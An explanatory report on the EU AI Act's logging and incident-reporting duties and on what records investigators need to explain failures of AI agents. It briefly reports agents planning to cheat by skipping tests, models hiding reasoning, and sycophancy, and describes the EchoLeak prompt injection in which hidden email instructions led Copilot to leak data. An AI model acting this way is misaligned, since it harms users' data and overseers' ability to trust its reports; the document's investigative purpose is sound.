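# Legally required AI logs and their use in incident investigations

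## Logs, agents and what an investigation asks of a record

A logging mandate is a legal duty to record events automatically, to keep the records, or both. Aviation and securities trading have had such duties for decades. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in categories such as credit scoring and recruitment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Part of the purpose is to let people find out afterwards why a system failed. A compliance log is the record a company keeps because a mandate requires it.

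Compliance logs may not help much when the system that failed is an AI agent, meaning one that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. No one has been able to check, because the Act's logging duties do not yet apply and no investigator has worked from a log kept under them. The first duties take effect on 2 December 2027, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

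### What a log is, and how an agent fills one

A log is a record of events in a computer system, and each entry describes one event. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines an event as something observable that occurs in a computing asset. In an invented example from Zhao, a firm's document agent sends an email, and the log entry holds the agent's name and version, the account it acted for, the tool it used, the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment, the number of the permission that covered the email, and the time to the second. The entry does not show what the email was about or why the agent sent it.

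To see where such entries come from, it helps to follow an agent through one cycle of work. The language model at its centre only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, the scaffolding (some authors call it a "harness"), builds the model's prompts and carries out its tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffolding assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request.
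2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool.
3. If the model requested a tool, the scaffolding runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The first model call produces two items, a piece of reasoning and a request to print the README. The request includes the exact command, the folder and an identifier. Running the command produces another item, the file's contents, under the same identifier. An agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps it took in one run.

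An activity log is the full record of an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want a log for each component, including the scaffolding, so that investigators can assess how each contributed to an incident. Different organisations can write different parts of the log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever runs the agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while the operator of a tool, such as a flight-booking site, sees only the requests that reach the tool.

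Some of this material is easy to lose. The assembled prompt is usually lost once the request ends unless somebody logs it (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*). When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, so later prompts no longer contain the early steps in readable form.

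Investigators need to take even more care with the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In Bolin's example, the reasoning item consists of a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Even the full text has limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite evidence that the text does not always match the reasoning behind an action, and that penalising such thoughts in training can lead models to hide the behaviour. Investigators can get a good hypothesis from a chain of thought, but should confirm it with other evidence.

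The agent's closing message is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent whose transcript ends with a message that it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Five jobs for a record

People keep records to prove compliance, detect trouble as it happens, find the cause of one incident, assign blame, and study patterns across many incidents. A record that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another. Scarfone and Souppaya advise organisations to log for a purpose and warn that more data is not necessarily better.

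Detection, for instance, must be fast but needs hardly any storage. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages in a chat application without keeping the chat. A company could monitor its agents closely this way and still have no records to give an investigator a week later.

Proving compliance depends on the log having particular fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many other events it contains. But a log with an approval for every tool call could satisfy an auditor and still contain nothing about why a call went wrong.

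To assign blame, an investigator needs to trace the chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data. With only a log of the last request, an investigator could find where the data came from but not who started the task.

Studying patterns requires fields that mean the same thing in every report, but such fields leave out detail. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification would label both as collisions with similar harms and similar technical causes, which is enough for counting collisions but not for preventing another.

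*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment of agents that checked the identity of applicants for consumer credit. US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons. Most agent frameworks produced logs adequate for debugging, but in this deployment, without extra software, none produced a record of an individual decision that could support those reasons. One agent retrieved documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results, so the engineers had to record the messages between agents as well as the model calls. The evidence comes from one deployment, reported by the engineers who built it, but the problem seems general because debugging logs are designed to show how the software ran, not to explain the decision about a particular applicant.

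*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* goes further, arguing that tagging an ordinary log "for compliance" does not make it evidence, because evidence needs a structure fixed in advance and a guarantee of completeness. This is a design argument, not a finding, but it fits what happened to Guda and colleagues.

### Four questions

An incident investigation has to establish what happened, why, who or what authorised it, and whether it could happen again. Zhao's example of an invented firm shows that a set of logs can provide better evidence on some of these points than on others.

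The firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March, the agent sends an email with an attachment to a press address. Three logs are relevant: the agent's own log, the log of a server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

The agent's log and the gateway's log agree on the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, so what happened is clear enough. It is also fairly clear that the required authorisation was missing. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under a user's account, but the firm's policy requires a permission from the server naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server's log contains none. If that log is complete, the firm's statement is false. It remains unclear what the user understood when confirming and who is legally responsible.

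The logs contain almost no evidence of why this happened, because they don't include the prompt, the document text or the chain of thought. The user may have typed the press address, a document in the folder may have contained hidden instructions (an attack known as prompt injection), or the model may have produced the address unprompted. The log entries are consistent with all three explanations, so they do not allow causal attribution, which means establishing which step or component of a system caused an outcome.

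Whether it could happen again depends partly on configuration. The firm had set no limit on the domains its agent could email, although the task involved a single outside lawyer, so the same error remains possible until someone sets one. It is harder to estimate how often the agent would repeat the error. Investigators can try replay, which means rerunning a recorded trajectory, unchanged or with one step altered, to learn what caused the outcome. But agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent misdirects an email in one run out of ten, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that ten independent replays will show no misdirected email. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the company behind the model may have updated or retired it since the incident, in which case the replay tests a different system.

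### Seven tests of a record

Whether investigators can use a record to answer the four questions depends on seven of its properties, and a failure on any one can stop an investigation.

- Coverage: did anyone record this system, and this action, at all? Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that SWE-agent, a widely used scaffolding for coding agents, had saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.
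- Content: does the entry hold the details that matter? Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits both the query and the data that came back.
- Timing: can an investigator put the events in order? In Zhao's case the server logs one approval four seconds before the gateway logs the delivery, so clocks that disagreed by five seconds could reverse the order.
- Integrity: can an investigator tell whether someone has changed or falsified the record? Dai and colleagues made a scaffolding write false records in 28 runs, and its own cryptographic seal verified every one.
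- Retention: does the record still exist when somebody needs it? Zhao imagines a server log that disappears in a storage migration, after which nobody can decide whether one email had approval.
- Access: can the investigator obtain the record? In a scenario from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the model's developer can trace this to poisoned training data while an outside regulator sees only the agent's outputs.
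- Joinability: can an investigator match records that different parties or systems hold? An internal audit at Guda and colleagues' deployment found tool-call logs that nobody could trace to the corresponding decisions about applicants.

A log's integrity does not guarantee its coverage, though software vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as if they were complete. Zhao gives a short proof that sealing a log cannot make up for a missing entry. The proof assumes that only the organisation running the agent writes the log, and that it can leave entries out. In one history, every email had approval. A second history is identical except that the agent also sent one unapproved email, which the organisation did not log. Both histories produce the same log, including the signatures. Any rule applied only to the log must therefore give the same verdict on both, although the claim "every email had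 approval" is true only of the first. The log alone cannot establish the claim, but a record from another writer, such as the mail gateway, can distinguish the two histories.

This matters in practice because records rarely have a second writer. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the scaffolding wrote the record. This is a bigger problem when an investigator needs to rule out a cause than when they already know that a harmful action took place and are looking for details, because ruling out a cause requires some assurance that nothing is missing.

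### What indirect evidence can show

Until companies have kept logs under the AI Act and an incident has occurred, any judgement about those logs has to rest on other evidence. The Act sets out what companies must be able to record, but not whether those records will be adequate. Zhao notes that Article 12, its logging provision, does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

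Flight recorders and trade reports are the best evidence on record-keeping mandates in general, since investigators have relied on both for decades. But an aircraft obeys known physics and a trade has a price and a quantity, while an agent can read and write almost anything, so success in those fields shows that a mandate can work, not that one for agent logs will. Failures probably carry over more readily. If investigators struggle to match records of something as standardised as a trade, they are unlikely to find agent logs easier. Crash recorders for automated cars are a closer comparison because software made the driving decisions, though driving is a far narrower task than an agent's.

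The agent incidents of 2026 involve the relevant kind of system, but companies and researchers kept any logs for their own reasons, not to meet a legal requirement. The public account also often comes from an organisation that was involved in the incident. These cases can show which records were useful for answering which questions, but not that a company doing only what the law requires would have had those records.

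In experiments, the researchers know the true answer, often because they planted the fault themselves, so they can measure how often a reader of the log finds it. But experiments are less realistic than actual incidents. The runs in Dai and colleagues' benchmark, for example, lasted at most seven minutes each. A theoretical proof such as Zhao's can show that no log of a certain kind could answer a certain question, but only under the proof's assumptions, and a log the proof doesn't cover may still be useless for a more ordinary reason. Companies' own documents are good evidence of what they say they keep and for how long, but poor evidence that the log of a particular run exists or is complete.

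## What incident investigators and safety researchers say they need

The most detailed list of what investigators would want from an AI agent's records comes from Ezell and colleagues (August 2025). They took their approach from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where analysts treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that can start in an organisation's routines long before anyone makes a mistake. They distinguish three kinds of cause for AI agents and list the records an investigator would need to test each one.

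### Which records test which cause

System factors are development choices that stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator could not have learned about those changes from the log of a flattering conversation.

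Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system stops accepting requests, the agent gives generic advice instead, although the agent itself has not changed.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carried out the task. A coding agent adding payments to a web application might overlook code that already exists (an error of observation), miss that subscriptions need repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making) or leave out error handling (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use the term only for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

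Incidents often have more than one kind of cause. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the agent's weak input filter is a system factor and the page is a contextual factor. Finding both is useful because the developer can improve the filter and the company using the agent can block the site.

The table condenses their list of eighteen kinds of information and shows which causes each can help to test.

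| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | | |
| User prompts; outside material the model received | | Yes | |
| Logs of scaffolding components | Yes | | |
| Chain of thought; responses and actions; log metadata such as timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as code | Yes | | |
| Settings such as model version and random seed; access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
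| Tool versions, instructions, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |

Cognitive errors have the fewest sources of evidence. Without the chain of thought, which does not always reflect the agent's actual reasoning, an investigator has to infer a misunderstanding from the agent's responses and actions, or try to reproduce it on the model. The table is based on judgement rather than experiment, and some of its entries are debatable. For instance, it does not list user prompts as evidence about cognitive errors, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish that an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request.

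Ezell and colleagues want only some of this in every incident report. They say a report should give the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation, and either a redacted activity log or only the log's non-sensitive parts. For each tool, it should also give the version, what the tool lets the agent do, whether it needs a login, and what it collects about the user.

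Safety researchers say developers and deployers should keep much more information and give it to investigators on request. This includes the full activity log of every component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. It also includes a change log for each new model version, covering training and scaffolding, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it (such as the contents of a shopping cart). For severe incidents, the researchers want developers to give investigators secure access to the system itself, possibly on the developer's premises.

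Even a full activity log would leave gaps. A browser agent may log only screenshots, which would not show an investigator whether the user had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could use it to steal confidential data by sending an email, which the victim did not have to open. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot followed the email's hidden instructions when the victim asked about a topic the email mentioned, such as onboarding new employees. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first working demonstration to January 2025, when Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed its servers in May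 and published an advisory on 11 June.

The public record establishes what the flaw was, how an attacker could use it and that Microsoft fixed it. It also suggests that no attacker used it. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes the flaw in one sentence and lists exploitation as "none", and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. How reassuring this is depends on who could have detected an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, where the provider's servers sent the request containing the stolen data, so the customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing.

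The public record does not show why Copilot complied. Its scaffolding failed to catch the malicious input and the harmful output, but outsiders do not know how the scaffolding works and know little about which emails would have succeeded. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. These two errors probably need different remedies.

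Ezell and colleagues name the records that would help investigators. A detailed activity log would contain the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, so investigators could see what reached the model and what got past the filters. The chain of thought might help to tell the two cognitive errors apart. The documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences would let them judge whether the patch addressed the cause. Reddy and Gujral did not have these last records, and could write only that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" added options to stop Copilot using outside communications in certain contexts.

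Copilot produces an audit log for customers, but the log does not include the wording of prompts or responses. According to Microsoft, its fields include the user, the time, the model version and the files or emails that Copilot accessed. Each message has an identifier, a marker for prompt or response, and a flag for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Each file or email also has a flag for detected prompt injection, but the EchoLeak email was designed to evade that detection, so its flag would presumably not have been set. A customer who already suspected the email could have looked for it in the list of accessed items, but would have learned little about why Copilot followed the email's instructions.

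Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that users could make Copilot draw on a file without the audit record naming the file. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025.

### What each investigator can reach

A company may hold every record on the list but not share it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access means having the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data and the training records, as the developer does. Grey-box access means having the logs, system prompt, document store and tool-call records but not the model's internals, which is the usual position of a company that runs an agent on someone else's model. Black-box access means having only inputs, outputs and timing, and is typically where an outside regulator starts. Real cases don't always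 fit these categories; a Copilot customer with an audit log but no system prompt has something between grey-box and black-box access.

In their scenario of the financial agent and the fraudulent product, the steering goes on for several weeks before the agent makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. Each investigator gets a different distance:

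- The model's developer links the steering to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence.
- The firm reruns the parts it controls. The suspect document entry does not reproduce the behaviour alone, and the transaction checks ran as configured. This counts against two explanations without identifying the right one, and the firm reports medium confidence.
- The regulator shows, using a substitute model, that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs. The developer has since updated the model, and the regulator's confidence is low.

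Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the answer in advance, so the example illustrates their point but does not test it, and nobody has tried their procedure on a set of real investigations. "High confidence" may also be too strong, because they warn elsewhere that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Digital forensics has a long-standing rule that investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this "order of volatility" to AI systems. From the most to the least volatile, they list:

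1. the memory of the chips running the model
2. the assembled prompt
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the working memory of the computer running the scaffolding
5. the logs of requests and responses
6. the document store
7. saved tool-call records and the agent's long-term memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

A logging mandate applies to the fifth item. It could also preserve the second and third if it required companies to copy prompts and tool calls into the log before they disappear. It does not help with the last two. These are the most stable and often the most useful for investigating poisoned data, but they usually stay with the developer. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the first party harmed to obtain.

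### Beyond a single case

To learn how common a failure is and whether a fix works, safety researchers need records of many runs, including runs in which nobody was harmed. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry collect near misses as well as accidents, and they intend their framework to cover events that could plausibly have led to harm. As far as anyone knows, EchoLeak was a near miss. A company that saved full logs only after an injury or a loss would have no full logs of near misses.

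Existing incident databases cannot supply the missing detail because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. For example, one database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", but fuller records might have shown whether the instructions given to human raters were at fault. Each developer has detailed logs of its own systems but little incentive to share them. Ezell and colleagues hope that mandatory reporting to governments will combine this detail with the databases' coverage of many companies.

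This would work only if the records were comparable. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) states that each system architect currently interprets the legal text independently to decide what to log. Two companies could both comply and still produce logs that a researcher cannot combine. The exact wording of requests matters too. Ezell and colleagues note that models can succeed at a task in English and fail at it in another language, a pattern nobody could find in logs that recorded only "user request received".

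Researchers also need base rates, meaning how often a failure occurs per run. Suppose companies report ten incidents with one version of an agent and two with another. If the first version ran a million times and the second a hundred thousand, the second has twice the incident rate. Comparisons like this need records of all runs, not only the flagged ones. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs of all activity by default, at least for an initial period, which would provide those records, although they recommend it for the sake of investigations.

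Investigators and safety researchers say they need the exact model version to group incidents that involve the same system and to reconstruct an incident. Replaying an incident requires the same version in the same runtime environment, and sometimes the scaffolding code and access to the model's internals. Logging the version does not keep it available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose adding "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. Without it, an outside investigator has to trust that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm.

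### When an event log is not enough

Some researchers argue that even a thorough log of an agent's actions would miss what matters. An ICML 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight rather than from a single bad output. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between person and machine, the system's intended and actual roles, when a person checked its work, how misunderstandings were resolved, and who owned the final decision.

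If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the system ranked low, an ordinary log would contain the ranking, the model version and the time of the rejection. An investigator could not tell from it whether the recruiter treated the ranking as advice or as a decision already made. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. Neither example shows that investigators would do better with the extra fields, but real logs can omit this kind of information. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging software let its engineers trace model calls in detail and recorded which customer organisation had used the system, but not which person had overseen it.

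Existing guidance covers some of this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Under that standard, audit logs should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. These fields would identify the recruiter but would not record what the recruiter understood.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes a more formal argument about yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether confidential information crossed an internal barrier. A record answers such a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, always gives the correct answer. As in Zhao's proof, no such procedure exists if two sequences of events leave the same record but have different answers, but Janssen's argument applies even when no log entry is missing.

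In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read a "deal room" of confidential information and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log records both actions as permitted. The barrier failed if the message drew on the confidential material, but the log is identical whether it did or not.

Janssen concludes that settling such a question requires a record with labels that tie events to legal categories (this source was confidential, this recipient was on the wrong side of the barrier) and links between events (this message drew on that document). Investigators also need these labels and links to determine whether a person could have intervened, which depends on who had the authority to stop the agent and how much time they had. They need them as well to determine whether a permission was valid when the agent used it, which depends on its scope and on any revocation.

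The argument is sound for the log Janssen has in mind, which contains only the action, the time and whether the action was permitted. It is weaker against a full activity log, which would include the text that one agent read and the text that the other sent. An investigator who found a confidential figure in both would have good evidence of a leak. Paraphrase is harder to detect, but it can also break Janssen's links. Janssen accepts that they fail when summarising destroys the trail or when a person carries information from one screen to another. With several agents, the text may also be scattered across logs, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log then contains the complete decision.

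Janssen has designed an experiment to measure how much adding links and labels to an action log helps. Three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases, one using a bare action log, one using a log with links, and one using a log with both links and labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen had not run the experiment when the report appeared in July 2026. A positive result would not make labelled records trustworthy, because a company can label events falsely.

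### Privacy and cost

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that complete activity logs contain personal information and are expensive to store, and that confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping or sharing them. They propose that companies keep full logs for a limited period and extend it if an investigation begins. Companies could also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's accounts.

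Some developers offer approved customers contracts under which they store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies. Such limits could reduce misuse, but a malicious email can still manipulate a trustworthy customer's agent, and there would be no log of it.

At the company described in *Engaged AI Governance*, identifying the individual overseer would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy. Janssen does not discuss privacy or cost, although someone would have to build the labels and links before any incident occurred. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider adoption the harder problem. They argue that companies will prepare for investigations only if doing so is cheap and happens by default.

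Legal risk may also discourage companies from documenting incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that companies are unsure how doing so affects their liability. If only regulators can see the details, the public cannot check the regulators' conclusions, and the regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends.

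Logs kept for a limited period are also useful only if someone notices the incident before that period ends. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the agent had been steering clients for weeks before the unauthorised transaction, so the logs of the earliest conversations could be deleted first.

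## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged, kept and handed over

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, but is much less specific about what those logs must contain. It divides responsibility for the logs between the system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

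*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the 2024 Act's duties but did not reword the provisions in this table.

| Article | Who | Duty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
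| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical and quality documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs under its control | On a reasoned request |
| 73 | Mainly the provider | Report and investigate serious incidents | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | On request |

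### Article 12: a duty to be able to log

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it. The second is post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to track how its system performs once customers have it. The third is the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

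All three purposes concern detecting problems more than explaining them. For example, a provider that tracks the daily average of its credit scores might notice that something went wrong on Tuesday but be unable to explain any individual score from that day. Finding the cause of an incident is not a listed purpose, although an investigator could argue that it belongs under post-market monitoring.

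Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a police watchlist. Its logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not require anyone to keep the image if the software fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, because there is no match. It also omits the software version and the threshold for declaring a match, which an investigator of a false match would probably ask for first.

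For every other high-risk system, the provider decides which events are relevant. Article 13 requires the provider to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, but this covers only the events the provider chose to record.

### Keeping the logs

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law.

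An "appropriate" period for keeping logs could be much longer than six months. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not learn for a year that the same software rejected most applicants over fifty. But the Act doesn't set separate periods for different uses, and a company that deletes all its logs after six months can cite the only minimum the Act gives for logs.

The duty covers only logs under the company's control, which matters more for agents than for most software. Suppose the credit-scoring firm runs its agent on another company's language model and buys credit histories from a bureau. The firm's scaffolding produces one log, the model company may keep its own log of the prompts and outputs, and the bureau has a log of the requests it received. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not require the firm or the bank to obtain logs they don't control. Article 19 does not bind the model company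 or the bureau either, because they are suppliers rather than the provider of the high-risk system.

Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the European Union's amending regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A careful provider could use the agreement to secure the supplier's logs. But if Article 12 requires only a minimal log, the provider does not need the supplier's logs to comply, and the supplier can refuse to share them.

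Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation far longer than logs, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation covers the system's design, development and testing, and the changes the provider made over its lifetime. Ezell and colleagues want these records for testing system factors. Seven years after an incident, an investigator might therefore be able to read how the developer built the agent but have no record of what it did that day. Smaller companies may supply the documentation in a simplified form, and the amending regulation extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

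### Handing the logs over

Under Article 21(2), a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. The Act gives injured people and outside researchers no right to see the logs. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) for documents created or kept under the Act. The authority must request them from the company where necessary.

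The amending regulation also gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That would include an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system and keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Other authorities supervise most other systems. For example, the national financial supervisor would normally be responsible for a bank's credit-scoring agent.

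An order to retain data can require a company to keep logs for longer than six months, but only if the logs still exist. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty. A company could lawfully delete its logs after six months, and the Office could still pursue the infringement for another four and a half years, but without those logs.

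### What must happen after an incident

Article 73 applies to serious incidents. According to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, these are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

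The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A company that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

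After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The company whose product may be at fault therefore conducts the first investigation. During that investigation, it must cooperate with the authorities and inform them before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that evidence be preserved after an incident, but the rule is narrow. It covers alterations to the system during the provider's investigation. It does not mention logs, so it does not stop a company from deleting them on schedule after six months. It also does not bind the supplier of the underlying model, which may retire the version that was running at the time of the incident. Once the provider has informed the authorities, the rule no longer prevents alterations.

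Whether an event counts as a serious incident depends on what led to the harm. A provider may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report if its log cannot show what its agent contributed. A more detailed log would make that conclusion harder to reach, so a company worried about liability has some reason to log less.

The Commission's draft guidance counters part of this by including indirect causes, such as a faulty credit assessment that leads to the denial of a loan, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The law firm concludes that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty, except that companies in sectors with equivalent rules of their own would report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. Deployers would also have to report an incident themselves if the provider does not answer within 24 hours,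 according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the finished guidance, but the Commission did not open a consultation on the draft, with a reporting template, until September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The guidance was still unpublished when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress after the omnibus appeared in July 2026.

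Under Article 86, people who consider that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. It does not mention logs, and the Act leaves the deployer to find whatever record it needs to explain the decision honestly.

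### Which duties apply already

The duties in Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26 begin on different dates for two groups of high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring, they begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

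The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Setting up the authorities was still a problem in the summer of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only five member states whose single contact points the Commission listed without reservation, and three more that still had to finalise their choice. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That is a fair description for logging, since Article 12 is as open-ended as before.

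Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the two later dates. Both are right in a sense. Article 73 formally applies because it sits in a chapter that the legislators did not postpone, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those does not yet apply. The Commission reasoned that duties outside the postponed sections therefore "do not yet have practical effect", in a presentation on the proposal circulated by the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Its example was Article 86, but the same logic covers Article 73. For now, a provider whose AI recruitment agent discriminated against thousands of applicants would have no duty to report it under Article 73.

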